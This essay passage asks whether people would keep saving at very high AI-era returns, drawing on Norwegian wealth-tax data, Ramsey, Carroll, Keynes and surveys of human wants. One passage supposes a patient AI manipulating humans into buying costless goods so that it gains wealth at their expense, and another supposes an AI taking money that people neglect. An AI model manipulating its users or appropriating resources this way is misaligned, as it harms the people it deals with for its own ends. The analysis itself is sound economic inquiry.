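Ring's study comes closer than most to a direct test of the two effects. Norway taxes net wealth above a threshold at about 1% a year, and 12 to 15% of taxpayers pay. In 2010 the tax authorities introduced a new statistical model for valuing homes. It adjusted values separately for each municipality, so the assessed value of similar houses could jump at a municipal boundary even though market prices did not. Ring compared households that had to pay the tax, or more of it, as a result with otherwise similar neighbours across the boundary who did not. Banks report most financial savings directly to the tax office, so households could do little to hide money and appear to be saving less.

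Households increased their net financial saving by 3.76 kroner for each additional krone of annual wealth tax they faced. Ring also separated the two effects, since some households mainly owed more tax while others mainly kept less of each additional krone they saved. The income effect of the larger tax bill raised saving by more than the lower reward for saving reduced it.

In his working paper, Ring calculates that an EIS between 0.02 and 0.15 would explain such behaviour, and that values above 0.5 don't fit. The results support a γ of at least 2, but they should not go straight into the formula. A saver who lived forever would cut her consumption by less than a krone for each krone of tax. Ring's households saved almost four extra kroner per krone of tax because they were on average close to retirement and, he suggests, wanted to cover future tax bills while they still had good earnings.

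These households hardly reduced their consumption. They paid for almost all of their extra saving by working more, mostly by retiring later. If people respond to a higher return in the opposite way, they would mainly retire earlier. The result is hard to apply once machines do the work, because people could then no longer adjust how long they work and would have to adjust their consumption instead.

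Studies in Denmark and Switzerland found that wealth taxes substantially reduce the wealth people declare. Ring attributes much of the difference between these findings and his own to evasion, because the Swiss figures are self-reported and the Danish tax of the 1980s fell on the richest 2%, who were better able to avoid it. His own results come mainly from households between the 85th and 90th percentiles of wealth, so we can learn little from them about the people at the very top, whose choices would dominate the total.

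### Fast growth, habits and the limits of the evidence

Evidence from fast-growing countries points towards more saving. These countries tend to save a lot, and *Saving and growth with habit formation* (Carroll, Overland and Weil, 2000) cites evidence that the growth mostly comes first. This is hard to explain with the standard model, in which people who expect to be richer should save less. The paper shows that habits can explain it, if people judge their consumption partly against what they are used to. A family whose income suddenly doubles is at first delighted with a small increase in spending, and it saves the rest of the extra income while its habits catch up.

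If humans met very high returns in the same way, they would save most at the start, when saving matters most. Their later saving would depend on how strong the habits are. Suppose satisfaction depends on consumption divided by the square root of the level one is used to. Once consumption is growing steadily, a saver with γ = 3 behaves as if γ were 2, and one with γ = 2 as if it were 1.5. At a return of 30%, the second saver would save 64% of her income instead of 48%, and consume about 11% of her wealth a year. Such habits slow the loss considerably, but they can't bring m below the 1% that the formula gives at γ = 1.

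All of these studies observe people whose returns differ by a few percentage points. Ring's tax changed the return by about one point, but the estimate depends on how people respond to a change of 25 points or more. The change in consumption would be even further outside the range studied. If the return on 100 units of wealth rises from 5% to 30%, a saver with γ = 2 should immediately raise her consumption from 3 to 15.5 units a year. By the time the AI's wealth has grown a millionfold, 46 years later, she should be consuming about 4,000 times as much as before the change. Nobody has measured γ at that level of consumption, and the formula assumes that it stays the same. If γ fell to 1 as people grew richer, they would end up consuming 1% of their wealth a year, and if it rose to 3, they would consume 20%.

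## Why a person with satisfied wants would still save

The formula for saving at high returns doesn't allow for people having all they want, as many who expect abundance imagine they will. In the earlier arithmetic, a person who owned 100 and wanted a fixed 5 a year kept 83% of her potential wealth at a return of 30%. That figure assumes she reinvests everything she doesn't want to consume, but it isn't obvious why she would if she has no use for the money.

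### Ramsey's ceiling on enjoyment

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Frank Ramsey worked out how much of its income a nation should save. He assumed that economic means can provide only up to a maximum rate of enjoyment, which he called Bliss. People may reach Bliss through satiation, when they enjoy life as much as they possibly can and have "no use for more income or leisure". They may also reach it because further capital produces nothing extra, or they may approach it forever without reaching it.

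Ramsey refused to discount later enjoyment, so ρ is zero in his main argument. The purpose of saving is then to reach Bliss sooner, and he derived the rule

saving × value of one more unit of consumption = Bliss − present enjoyment.

Ramsey credits John Maynard Keynes with a simple way to understand his saving rule. In Ramsey's illustration, a family reaches Bliss, 8 units of enjoyment a year, at an income of £5,000. It currently earns £500. If it spends £200 and saves £300, it enjoys 3 units a year, which is 5 short of Bliss. If it saved £1 less, it would need an extra three-hundredth of a year to reach the same wealth, and everything after that would come later too. The family loses 5/300, or a sixtieth, of a unit of enjoyment through the delay. Spending the extra pound adds about the same amount, so the family can't improve on its plan. Ramsey admitted that his rule requires much more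 saving than anyone would normally suggest.

The family saves because its wants are still unsatisfied, so its saving doesn't support the view that satiated humans would save nearly everything. Once its income reaches £5,000, the right-hand side of the rule is zero and the family has no reason to save another pound. At the end of his paper, Ramsey describes a settled society in which the patient families have exactly the income they need for Bliss and have stopped accumulating, while the impatient ones live at subsistence level.

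The earlier formula leads to the same conclusion. If the value of another unit falls in a straight line to zero at the ceiling, γ is 1 when a person consumes half of the ceiling, 9 at nine tenths and 99 at 99%. People with a very high γ consume nearly all of their income. So someone who gets rich through her own saving saves a smaller share of her income as she approaches satiation, and never builds up much more wealth than she can use.

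### What becomes of the surplus

A large surplus can still arise if the return jumps. Suppose a woman owns 100, earns 5% a year on it and wants to spend exactly 5 a year. If the return rises to 30%, her income is 30, which is 25 more than she wants to spend. She would enjoy life just as much whether she reinvested the 25, gave it away or forgot about it, so satiation gives her no reason to choose one of these over another.

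What a person with satisfied wants does with her surplus greatly affects the estimate. Suppose she consumes 5 a year, and any surplus she doesn't reinvest is lost to human wealth. After 20 years she has 83% of her potential wealth if she reinvests the whole surplus, 46% if she reinvests nine tenths of it, and 4% if she reinvests half. Her wants are equally modest in all three cases, so wanting little doesn't imply saving much, although people who reason about abundance often assume it does.

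If she gives her surplus to other people, the wealth is transferred, and how much of it is lost depends on what they do with it. Recipients who are far from satiated may consume much of it. If the government taxed the surplus away, she would have no selfish reason to protest, since she would lose nothing she values. The effect on human wealth would depend on whether the government invested the revenue or spent it on consumption. If she neglected the money, whoever managed it, possibly an AI system, might take it. Any machines left idle would neither satisfy anyone's wants nor produce more machines.

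### Heirs, precaution and inertia

The most familiar reason to keep more than one can use is to leave it to children. Economists distinguish two versions of this motive. In a dynastic model, parents care about how satisfied their descendants will be. If the descendants can also be satiated, providing for them takes little money when returns are high. At a 30% annual return, a family that starts with one heir and grows by 2% a year needs an endowment of 17.9 to pay every descendant 5 a year forever. A woman with 100 could fund this and have 82 left.

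In the other version, which economists call the joy of giving, parents value the size of the gift itself, so they may keep saving however rich their children are. In *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, Carroll (2000) doubts that the dynastic version describes wealthy Americans, few of whom name leaving an inheritance as a main reason to save.

Caution is another reason to hold more than current wants require. Ramsey thought the possibility of wars and earthquakes was the most serious thing his theory left out. He also noted that future inventions could raise the level of Bliss, so people might save for wants they don't have yet. These motives justify only a limited reserve. A person who fears losing half her wealth might hold twice as much as she needs, but would hardly need a million times as much. Concern for the distant future could justify far more, because some of people's goals for it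 can absorb any amount of wealth.

People may also save simply because they never decide to spend. Someone who owns shares in a company that reinvests its profits gets richer without making any decision. In a 2026 interview with Trammell and Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, Patel pointed out that most of Mark Zuckerberg's wealth is Meta stock. Zuckerberg could have Meta pay out its wealth and spend the money, Patel said, but he prefers to let it compound and have the company build data centres. Patel sees this as a taste for accumulation, but an owner who never thought about the matter would also leave the money in the company.

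Inertia is a weak basis for an estimate, though, because its effect depends on existing financial arrangements. Satiated owners will save nearly everything if most companies reinvest their profits, but if companies pay profits into accounts that earn little, the owners will leave the money there. How AI systems manage a client's money when she gives no instructions could therefore matter more than her own wants.

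### Wealth as an end in itself

The most direct explanation for why such a person would still save is that they want wealth itself, or the power and status that come with it. Carroll proposed a simple model of this motive in a paper first circulated in 1998. He calls it the "Capitalist Spirit" model, after Max Weber's account of people who pursue wealth for its own sake.

A person starts with wealth w, consumes c over her lifetime and still has w − c at the end. One more unit of consumption adds c^(−γ) to her satisfaction. One more unit of remaining wealth adds (w − c + 1)^(−α), where α measures how fast she tires of wealth, just as γ measures how fast she tires of consumption. The added 1 keeps the first unit of remaining wealth from being infinitely valuable, so a poor person may prefer to keep nothing. Anyone who keeps something consumes up to the point where

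c^(−γ) = (w − c + 1)^(−α).

When wealth w is large, consumption c is roughly w^(α/γ), where α and γ measure how quickly the appeal of extra wealth and extra consumption fades. If the appeal of wealth fades more slowly (α < γ), people consume a smaller fraction of their wealth as they get richer.

Carroll solves the case where α is 1 and γ is 2, so that consumption rises roughly with the square root of wealth. His solution gives these figures:

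| Starting wealth | Consumed over a lifetime | Fraction kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 10 | 2.9 | 71% |
| 100 | 9.6 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 99.5 | 99% |

Between the last two rows, wealth rises a hundredfold but consumption rises only about tenfold, so the fraction of wealth consumed falls by about 90%. Under the earlier formula, that fraction doesn't depend on wealth, so adding a taste for wealth is enough to make richer people save a larger share.

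No one in this model is ever fully satiated, but the result would be even stronger if they were. If consuming more than 5 a year added nothing, the slightest pleasure in owning more would make a person save all the rest. Carroll similarly argues that even modest greed is enough to make people save, as long as it fades more slowly than the pleasure of consuming.

His model covers a whole lifetime in one step, but he says its main lessons carry over to many periods. Suppose people apply the square-root rule every year, earn a 30% return, and start by consuming 5% of their wealth. The fraction they consume falls to 0.5% after about 16 years, and in the end they retain 69% of their potential wealth. That is much closer to the result for fixed wants than to the zero retained by people who always consume 5%. If they start at 15.5%, as the saver with γ = 2 does in the earlier formula, they retain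 23%, and an AI that began with 1% of all wealth ends up with about 4%.

These results depend on α being well below γ. If α were 1.8 instead of 1, a hundredfold rise in wealth would multiply consumption by 63, and people who started at 5% would retain only 16%. If α equalled γ, the fraction they consumed would level off as they got richer, and they would eventually lose nearly everything. Carroll suggests how to estimate such parameters from data on wealth and consumption, but he picked his values to make the equation easy to solve.

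Assuming that rich people like wealth is also a suspicious way to explain why they accumulate it. Carroll quotes the economist Joan Robinson's complaint that utility maximisation is a circular idea, since one can always assume that people enjoy whatever they do. He answers with testimony from and about the rich. The oil magnate H. L. Hunt called money "just a way of keeping score", and others said that they wanted power or the means to do good.

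Carroll argues that these motives are practically indistinguishable in a model of saving. That is reasonable for a single lifetime, but the estimate covers a longer period, so it matters what each saver plans to do with the fortune. The philanthropist saves money to give away, and the recipients may consume it. Someone who wants power may have to spend much of her wealth to exercise it. Only the score-keeper closely resembles a patient AI in the long run.

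### The same assumption in recent work on AI

Luo, Nie and Zou (2021), in *Wealth in the Utility Function and Consumption Inequality*, note that economists increasingly include a taste for wealth in their models. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, applies this taste for wealth to the AI investment boom and asks whether a boom based on excessive optimism could leave the economy permanently richer.

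In his model, AI shifts income from workers to capitalists, who save more as they get richer. Their saving lowers the interest rate, which makes a larger stock of capital worth maintaining. The economy can therefore settle at either a low or a high level of capital. It won't move from the low level to the high one if investors value capital correctly, but it can if they temporarily overvalue capital and build enough before they discover their mistake.

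The capitalists' satisfaction is the logarithm of their consumption plus θ times their wealth W, where θ (theta) is the strength of their taste for wealth. In Carroll's terms γ is 1 and α is 0, because they never tire of wealth at all. When the economy has settled, they consume

ρW / (1 + θW)

a year. If ρ is 4%, they consume almost 4% of their wealth while θW is close to zero, 2% when it reaches 1 and 0.4% when it reaches 9. Their consumption never exceeds ρ/θ, however rich they become.

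The high-capital outcome depends on the taste for wealth. Without it, capitalists would require the same long-run return however rich they were, so greater wealth would no longer lower interest rates. Caballero assumes this taste, so we can't use his results to judge whether the owners of AI companies have it. His settled economy is also very different from one with lasting returns of 30%. Wealth in his economy has stopped growing, so the return is no higher than the fraction of their wealth that capitalists consume. If the return stayed above ρ forever, these capitalists would always gain by postponing consumption, so no plan would be best, as in the earlier case where γ was 0.5.

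In the interview with Patel, Trammell made a related argument that doesn't assume everyone likes wealth. Suppose one person quickly gets all she wants from capital, while another wants to explore the universe. The second person will save more and eventually own most of the wealth. Patel added that a couple of such people would be enough to shape the whole economy.

Imas objected that preferences don't usually work this way. People accumulate wealth partly to be admired, and the great industrialists of the past ended up building libraries. He had no reply to the claim that a few exceptions would be enough. Trammell said such exceptions have always existed but haven't taken over the economy because their heirs squandered the money or their foundations spent it. Owners who lived forever might avoid both.

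If Trammell is right, satiated people will own a shrinking share of human wealth, though a patient AI's wealth would also grow faster than theirs, as in Christiano's argument about patient investors.

### Whether satisfied owners would cause a slump

If the owners of AI have everything they want and workers have lost their wages, it isn't clear who will buy what the machines produce. Early in 2026, a scenario by the analysis firm Citrini Research made this worry famous. The firm's founder, James Van Geelen, presented it as a "thought exercise" (Fortune, 2026). In the scenario, AI replaces white-collar workers, their salaries disappear and the economy shrinks. At first the owners still invest, putting record profits straight back into computing power for AI.

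Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* describes what would have to happen, besides satiation, for output to fall even though the economy could produce more than ever. Income would have to move from people who would have spent it to owners who are already satiated, and firms would then have to cut production and investment because they expect fewer sales.

This requires several unlikely things to happen together. The owners must reach a hard limit on their consumption, since wants that merely weaken would still lead to some extra spending. The money they don't spend must also go uninvested. Normally, when people save more, interest rates fall until someone finds it worthwhile to borrow and build. In a podcast interview with Empiricrafting, Alex Imas explains that something like a floor under interest rates would have to block this process. The central bank and the government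 would also have to fail to respond effectively.

Imas says Trammell's first reaction to the essay was that it was "pretty dumb" because the conditions were so implausible. Imas replied that this was the point. Patel finds the investment condition especially hard to believe, since it would mean that people had invented machines able to do all human work but didn't want to build more of them. The economist Tyler Cowen argues more simply in Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) that producing more goods generates more income, and that if unemployment rises, prices fall until most people can buy a great deal.

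Cowen's answer is less reassuring for someone with no wages or assets, who may be unable to afford even very low prices. But that is a problem of distribution, and the economy as a whole could still grow rapidly. Imas also doubts that people would reach a hard limit, because they value things such as exclusivity and meaning as well as pleasure.

A patient AI makes a slump less likely still, because it would borrow and invest whatever satiated humans didn't want to consume. Output would keep growing, but humans might not get much of the gain. Suppose they own 99 units and lend them all at 5% to an AI that owns 1 unit and earns 30% on everything it invests. After one year, humans have about 104 units and the AI has 26, a fifth of the total. Competition between borrowers should push the interest rate much closer to 30%, but only if lenders move their money to whoever offers more, and people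 who already have everything they want might not bother.

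## Whether human wants have a limit

People can have everything they want only if their wants stop growing at some point. In 1930 Keynes predicted that they soon would, and the period his forecast covered is now close enough to its end that we can check it.

### Keynes's forecast for 2030

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes predicted that the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high a century later. He thought this would bring humanity within sight of ending the struggle for subsistence if there were no major wars and no large increase in population.

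Keynes divided needs into absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative needs, which they feel only if satisfying them makes them superior to others. He accepted that relative needs may be insatiable, because they rise with the general standard of living. He expected people to satisfy their absolute needs, perhaps quite soon, by which he meant that they would rather put their further energy into something other than getting richer. They might still want more goods, since someone who won't work an extra hour for them may still be glad to have them for free.

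Keynes suggested the fifteen-hour week, the most famous part of the essay, because he thought people were so used to working that they would be unhappy without any work. He proposed sharing out whatever work was left at three hours a day, and didn't calculate that figure from the work that production would require.

Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, notes that Keynes predicted both a rapid rise in productivity and a sharp fall in working hours. Income per person in Britain and the United States has risen by a factor within the range Keynes predicted, despite a world war and a much larger population. But a normal full-time week is still more than twice the fifteen hours he predicted. Households have spent most of their extra income on living better than people did in 1930.

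One explanation is that most people never received enough of the gains. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* argues that working hours stopped falling in the 1980s and that the well-off have taken most of the productivity gains since then. This may explain why ordinary workers haven't cut their hours, but not why the well-off would want more. Another explanation is that relative needs make up more of what people want than Keynes assumed. People may also get used to each new standard of living and then need more to feel better off. Absolute needs may have grown too, because people now need things that nobody could buy in 1930. The publisher's summary of Pecchi and Piga's *Revisiting Keynes*, a collection of essays on the forecast, says that Keynes imagined people "without the desire to consume for the sake of consumption".

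If human wants have a limit, it is probably above what rich countries consume today. People who work 37 hours a week instead of 15 are mostly choosing goods over leisure, although employers partly decide working hours and some people like their jobs. Owners in an automated economy could consume more without giving up leisure.

In Keynes's own example of compound interest, people's consumption also grew with their wealth. He traced Britain's foreign investments, worth £4 billion in 1930, to £40,000 of treasure that Queen Elizabeth received from Francis Drake and invested. The investments earned about 6.5% a year. Their owners brought half of this home to enjoy and left the other half invested, and Keynes believed that something similar had been going on for about 250 years. The share of wealth they consumed each year, m, was therefore 3.25% and never fell. If nobody had consumed any of the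 returns for the whole 350 years, the £40,000 would have grown to about £150 trillion. No economy of the time could have paid 6.5% on such a sum, but the calculation shows how much consuming half of one's income reduces wealth over several centuries.

### What people say they want

Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people on six continents how much money they would want in their "absolutely ideal life". People answered by choosing a prize in an imaginary lottery, as Bain (2022) explains in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life*. The prizes started at $10,000 and rose tenfold at each step to $100 billion, which would have made the winner the richest person in the world. The researchers said the chances of winning were the same for every prize. They used a lottery so that people wouldn't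 choose less money to avoid the work or risk of earning more.

In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia most chose $1 million or less. Depending on the country, 8% to 39% of people chose the full $100 billion. These people tended to be younger, to live in cities and to value power, success and independence.

If everyone had unlimited wants, everyone should have chosen the largest prize, so the result counts against the claim that all people have unlimited wants. The researchers also found no relation between people's choices and their country's economic development. If wants rose in proportion to income, people in rich countries should have chosen much larger prizes than people in poor ones. However, each prize was ten times the one before, which could hide moderate differences.

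But the question doesn't measure satiation very well. Someone who could enjoy only $10 million would lose nothing by taking $100 billion and ignoring the rest, so she needs another reason to choose the smaller prize. She might fear the attention that comes with a huge fortune, or want to seem modest. Because the prize is imaginary, she gives up nothing by refusing the larger sum. She is also thinking of today's goods, and can't say what she would pay for something that doesn't exist yet.

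Most people's wealth could grow a lot before reaching even a limit of $10 million. Someone who owns $100,000 and reinvests everything at a return of 30% would take 15 years to reach it. Wealth of $10 million would provide $500,000 a year at a return of 5% and $3 million a year at 30%.

The minority with unlimited wants has a disproportionate effect on the total. If 80 out of 100 people want $10 million each and the other 20 want $100 billion each, those 20 account for 99.96% of all the money wanted. Bain reports that people who chose the largest prize were more likely to say they would use it to help others, though their stated values showed no greater concern for other people.

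*Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, a study of 13,000 people in 49 countries, found that only about 15% considered the highest possible level of life satisfaction ideal. About a quarter were below the top of the scale but didn't want to be happier. Such people might stop increasing their consumption before they reached satiation, because they felt they had enough.

Actual lottery winners' behavior is more informative, although their prizes are much smaller. *Association Between Lottery Prize Size and Self-reported Health Habits*, a study of Swedish players, reports that winners spent their prizes and worked less, but that both changes were modest and spread evenly over many years. Winners were still more satisfied with their finances more than a decade later. The popular idea that they quickly squander everything is therefore mostly wrong. But anyone who wanted to enjoy a prize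 for the rest of her life would also spend it gradually, so their slow spending isn't evidence that they had run out of things they wanted.

These surveys compare different people at one moment, but the estimate depends on whether the same people want more as they get richer. Bain and Bongiorno examined this in *Are people's economic wants insatiable*, using 16 years of American survey data on 11,865 people. Earlier researchers had used the same data to argue that new wants always replace satisfied ones, but Bain and Bongiorno object that this argument relied on highly selective parts of the data.

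### Why a flattening curve is not satiation

Researchers have also looked for an income beyond which people's well-being stops rising. *Behavioral economics*, a paper on the happiness of Chinese investors, cites two estimates. Kahneman and Deaton put the level at $75,000, while Jebb and colleagues put it at $95,000 for how people judge their lives and starting at $60,000 for their emotional well-being. Many households in rich countries already earn this much, but even people who earn twice as much still spend most of their income, so they must want something that the surveys don't measure. Researchers also disagree about whether such a plateau exists.

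Well-being might instead keep rising with the logarithm of income, so that each doubling of income adds the same amount. Moving from $50,000 to $100,000 would then add as much well-being as moving from $5 million to $10 million. A raise of $10,000 would add about 90 times as much for someone on $50,000 as for someone on $5 million. Well-being on this curve never stops rising, but on a graph with dollars along the bottom the curve looks almost flat at high incomes, which is easy to mistake for a limit.

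A saver with a logarithmic curve (γ = 1) consumes the same fraction of her wealth however rich she is. She falls behind a patient AI slowly because she is willing to wait, not because she runs out of things to want.

Such a curve doesn't measure γ directly, though. People who rate their lives from 0 to 10 can't report gains beyond 10, and the step from 7 to 8 may not represent the same gain as the step from 8 to 9. Comparing rich and poor people at a single point in time also captures the satisfaction of being richer than others, which disappears if everyone gets richer together. The studies of saving, which suggested a γ of about 2 for the owners of capital, are a better guide to what people will consume.

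### New goods

In his interview with Patel, Trammell imagines someone in medieval Mongolia predicting the effects of automation. She might expect people to get all the yurts, yogurt and horses they want and spend the rest of their money on singers, since a machine can't replace a human singer. She would be right that people can own only so many yurts, but people later invented many other things to buy, and the share of income spent on singers stayed negligible. Trammell expects something similar to happen again, though he says either outcome is possible.

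He develops this idea in a talk, *New Products and Long Term Welfare*. He imagines a society, named after the Mongol Golden Horde, in which the only good is horses. More horses always make people better off, but their satisfaction can't rise above a certain limit. A middle-class American today seems to be above that limit, so no number of horses could make up for losing everything else she has. A new product raises the limit only if it does something older products can't, so a loaf of bread twice the usual size wouldn't raise it.

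Even with a ceiling of this kind on utility, people always gain a little from another horse, so their wants have no limit. At γ = 2, for example, doubling the number of horses halves the remaining distance to the ceiling.

*When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) gives the example of the banker Nathan Rothschild, who was enormously rich but died of an infection in 1836. More of the goods available at the time would have done little for him, while an antibiotic might have saved his life.

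Trammell and Jones also try to measure how much new and better goods have raised people's satisfaction. Their method uses what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. People will pay more if life has become better or if an extra dollar has become less important to them, and Trammell and Jones use interest rates to separate these two effects. They find that Americans' lifetime satisfaction has risen five- to sevenfold since 1940, while a standard calculation with a fixed ceiling gives only a doubling.

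These results are preliminary, and raising or lowering the interest rate by one percentage point changes the total gain by a factor of more than two. In the version that gives a sevenfold rise, the whole gain comes before 1980, and satisfaction then falls by half a per cent a year. The method also counts improvements that people don't buy, such as cleaner air. The results therefore provide some support for the idea that new goods raise the ceiling, but they can't show that new goods have kept doing so.

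### How new goods affect saving

People who expect an endless supply of new goods should consume less of their wealth today than the savers in the earlier formula, who want the same kinds of goods forever. They would still consume more of it than people whose wants are fixed.

In Trammell's model, a person spreads her consumption evenly over a range of products, and the value of another unit depends on how much she consumes of each. If her consumption and the number of products both double, another unit is worth as much as before. Her consumption can therefore grow faster before she starts to tire of it. If the number of products grows at a rate n, his condition for the interest rate implies that

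m = (ρ + (γ − 1)r) / γ − n.

Each percentage point of growth in the number of products lowers m by one point. At γ = 2, ρ = 1% and a return of 30%, m is 15.5% without new products and 10.5% if their number grows by 5% a year. People save more because they will have better things to buy later. Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023) quotes the abstract of a paper that uses this to explain how people can tire quickly of extra consumption and still save a lot. If the new products come as a surprise, m stays at 15.5%, because nobody saved up for them.

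This doesn't mean we can simply subtract n from the earlier estimates. Economists estimated γ by observing people who were already used to a flow of new products. Suppose the return is 5%, consumption grows by 2% a year and the number of products by 1%. An economist who ignores new products would conclude that γ is 2, while in Trammell's model it is 4. With γ at 4, the results at a return of 30% are:

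| Yearly growth in the number of products | Wealth consumed each year (m) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 22% |
| 7% | 16% |
| 15% | 8% |
| 20% | 3% |

If invention continues at its old pace while returns rise sixfold, people should consume even more of their wealth than the earlier formula suggested. The earlier figure of 15.5% is right only if the number of products starts to grow by about 7% a year. That number would have to grow by 20% a year to bring m down to 3%, nearly three times as fast as consumption of each product. If AI added only the same number of new products every year, the growth rate of the number of products would fall towards zero.

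### Whether new goods will be cheap

Rothschild's example can also support the opposite view. An antibiotic would have been worth a fortune to him, but a course of treatment now costs very little. If most future goods are like this, people could become far more satisfied without using many more resources.

New goods use few resources only if they are cheap and people want a limited amount of them. A low price isn't enough by itself, because the standard saver spends the same amount after a price cut and buys more goods. Antibiotics meet both conditions, since people don't want a second course after they recover.

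Computing seems to meet them less well. Patel points out that the number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold, while the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen. Trammell calls this a pessimistic reading of Moore's law, in which people run out of uses for computation so fast that its value halves every 18 months. But Patel also notes that renting an H100, a chip used for AI, costs more than it did three years ago, even though better chips exist. More capable AI can do more valuable work on the same chip. A good that people had begun to tire of can therefore become scarce again when someone finds a new use for it.

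A single expensive good could also absorb most of what people spend. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, imagines an economy that consumes everything it produces. Full automation makes an old good more plentiful and introduces a new one that people never tire of. For 14 years, output per unit of effort grows by 30% a year for both goods, and people devote all their extra capacity to the new one. After that, the old good keeps getting cheaper but the new one doesn't. People then spend a sixty-seventh of their budget on the old good, even though their consumption of it doubles every year, and the rest on the new one. Jess Riedel commented that novelty matters little here, because the result would be much the same if the second good had always existed. The example depends on people never tiring of the second good, and Trammell doesn't claim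 that such a good will appear.

Firms also have good reason to invent products for people with money to spend. *Unequal gains from product innovations* (2017) finds that firms introduced more new products for high-income households as those households' demand grew. The extra competition held down the prices of existing products in the same markets, so annual inflation was 0.65 percentage points lower for American households earning over $100,000 than for those earning under $30,000. If AI made the owners of capital much richer, firms would probably respond the same way, giving owners more to want and making what they already buy cheaper.

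### Wants that sellers create

Sellers also try to shape what people want. John Kenneth Galbraith argued that the process of satisfying wants also creates them, which economists call the dependence effect. Bain notes that advertisers spend huge sums persuading people to want things they previously didn't know or care about.

*Pharmaceutical Marketing and the Invention of the Medical Consumer* describes the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins's stronger view that the belief in unlimited wants is peculiar to the West, and that people in the richest societies feel a greater sense of lack as their wealth increases. Bain's results don't fit the first claim very well, since almost 40% of Indonesians chose the largest prize, compared with fewer than 20% of people in Britain. But the results suggest that culture affects how much people want, which Bain considers a reason to hope that societies could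 learn to want less.

AI could make persuasion more effective, because it can tailor an argument to each customer and keep trying. The effect on the estimate depends on who gets the money. In the interview with Empiricrafting, Imas imagines a company that sells someone a unique video game item at an enormous price. Like the paintings in the first section, such an item uses up almost no resources, so the sale barely reduces humanity's wealth unless an AI owns the company.

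Suppose humans own 99 units of wealth and a patient AI owns 1, both earn the same return, and the AI persuades humans to spend 1% of their wealth each year buying things from it that cost nothing to make. After 20 years, the AI would own 19% of all wealth. If humans had instead consumed that 1% a year, the AI would own only 1.2%. A patient AI would therefore have a strong motive to create new wants. People's own AI advisers could argue against such purchases, unless they deferred to what their owners wanted at that moment.

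### How fast wants grow compared with wealth

Since Keynes wrote, average consumption in rich countries has risen several-fold, roughly in step with income, with no clear sign of a limit. The surveys suggest that many people would eventually be content with a fixed amount, but far more than they have now. The estimate depends on how much richer people can become before their wants stop keeping pace.

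Suppose people start by consuming 5% of their wealth and earn a return of 30%. Their consumption grows as fast as their wealth until it reaches a ceiling, then stays constant while they reinvest the rest.

| Ceiling, compared with consumption today | Years to reach it | Wealth retained in the end | AI share in the end, from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0 | 83% | 1.2% |
| 100 times | 18 | 33% | 3% |
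| 10,000 times | 37 | 13% | 7% |
| 1,000,000 times | 55 | 5% | 16% |

If human consumption stops growing at a hundred times today's level, people still keep most of humanity's share, though only a third of their potential wealth. But this depends on how much they consume before they reach that ceiling. If they start by consuming 15.5% of their wealth, as the saver with γ = 2 does, they take 32 years to reach it. By the end they have kept less than half a per cent of their potential wealth, and the AI owns about three quarters of everything.

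Wants will probably keep growing but fall behind wealth, mainly because wealth would grow so fast. If income rises four- to eightfold in a century, as Keynes predicted, people have 33 to 50 years to get used to each doubling. With a return of 30% and 5% of wealth consumed each year, wealth would double in less than three years. AI might invent new goods at that speed, but people would still have to learn about them, come to want them and find time to use them.

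## What the very wealthy consume and save

A few people already live with something like the abundance that AI might bring. In 2018–2020 the 400 or so richest American households owned an average of $8 billion each (Balkir, Saez and colleagues, 2025, *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?*). At a 5% return, $8 billion earns over a million dollars a day. If people's wants have a limit at today's prices and with today's products, these households should have reached it and should consume a very small fraction of what they own.

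The consumption of the very wealthy is hard to observe because tax offices record what people earn and own but not what they consume. Economists have to infer it from income and changes in wealth, and their estimates depend heavily on what they count as income.

### Two ways to measure saving

Most of a rich person's wealth is in assets whose prices change, such as shares and houses. Her net saving is her income, excluding capital gains, minus what she consumes. Her gross saving is the whole increase in her wealth, including gains on assets she hasn't sold.

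In a 2019 talk, Fagereng and colleagues illustrated the difference between net and gross saving rates with two men called Paul and Richie. Both have an income of $100,000 before capital gains and save $10,000 of it, a net saving rate of 10%. Paul owns nothing, while Richie owns assets worth $1 million that rise in price by 2% over the year. Paul ends the year $10,000 richer and Richie ends it $30,000 richer. Richie's gross saving rate, which counts his $20,000 capital gain as both income and saving, is 25% ($30,000 out of $120,000).

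If Richie's assets had gained 30%, he would have saved 78% of his full income while living exactly as before. The estimate has to use gross saving, because that determines how fast his wealth grows. Net saving is better evidence of his wants, because it measures what he does with the money he actually receives. The rich can save most of their full income just by keeping shares that have gained value, so a high gross saving rate doesn't show that they have run out of things to want.

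### Saving by holding in Norway

Norway taxes wealth, so its tax office has records of what every household owns. Fagereng and colleagues combined these records for 2005 to 2015 with registers of shareholders and house sales. They calculated the median saving rate at each percentile of wealth, from the most indebted households to the richest.

Net saving is about 7% of disposable income for households from the 25th percentile upwards, and the richest 1% save hardly more than families in the middle. Gross saving, which includes capital gains, rises steeply, to about 50% of full income for the top 1%, because richer households own more assets, asset prices mostly rose in those years, and few owners sold anything to spend the gains. The study calls this behavior "saving by holding". When prices fell in 2008 and 2009, households likewise didn't save more to make up their losses.

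The pattern holds among people of the same age, earnings and education, and among people who had saved at the same rate in the past. It also extends beyond housing. Among households with substantial shareholdings, gross saving out of financial wealth rises much faster than net saving, although net saving also rises a little.

Norwegian households' wealth rose from about four times their yearly income in 1995 to about seven times in 2015. Without capital gains, it would have stayed near four times. If every wealth group had had the same net saving rate, the rise would have been almost the same.

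The richest 1% of Norwegians consume about half of their full income. That is close to the standard saver with γ = 2, who consumes 60% of her income at a return of 5% and 52% at 30%. We can also estimate their m. Out of a disposable income of 100, such a household consumes 93 and saves 7, and a gross saving rate of 50% implies capital gains of 86. If its assets rise in price by 5% a year, it owns about 1,720 and consumes 5.4% of that. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from different households.

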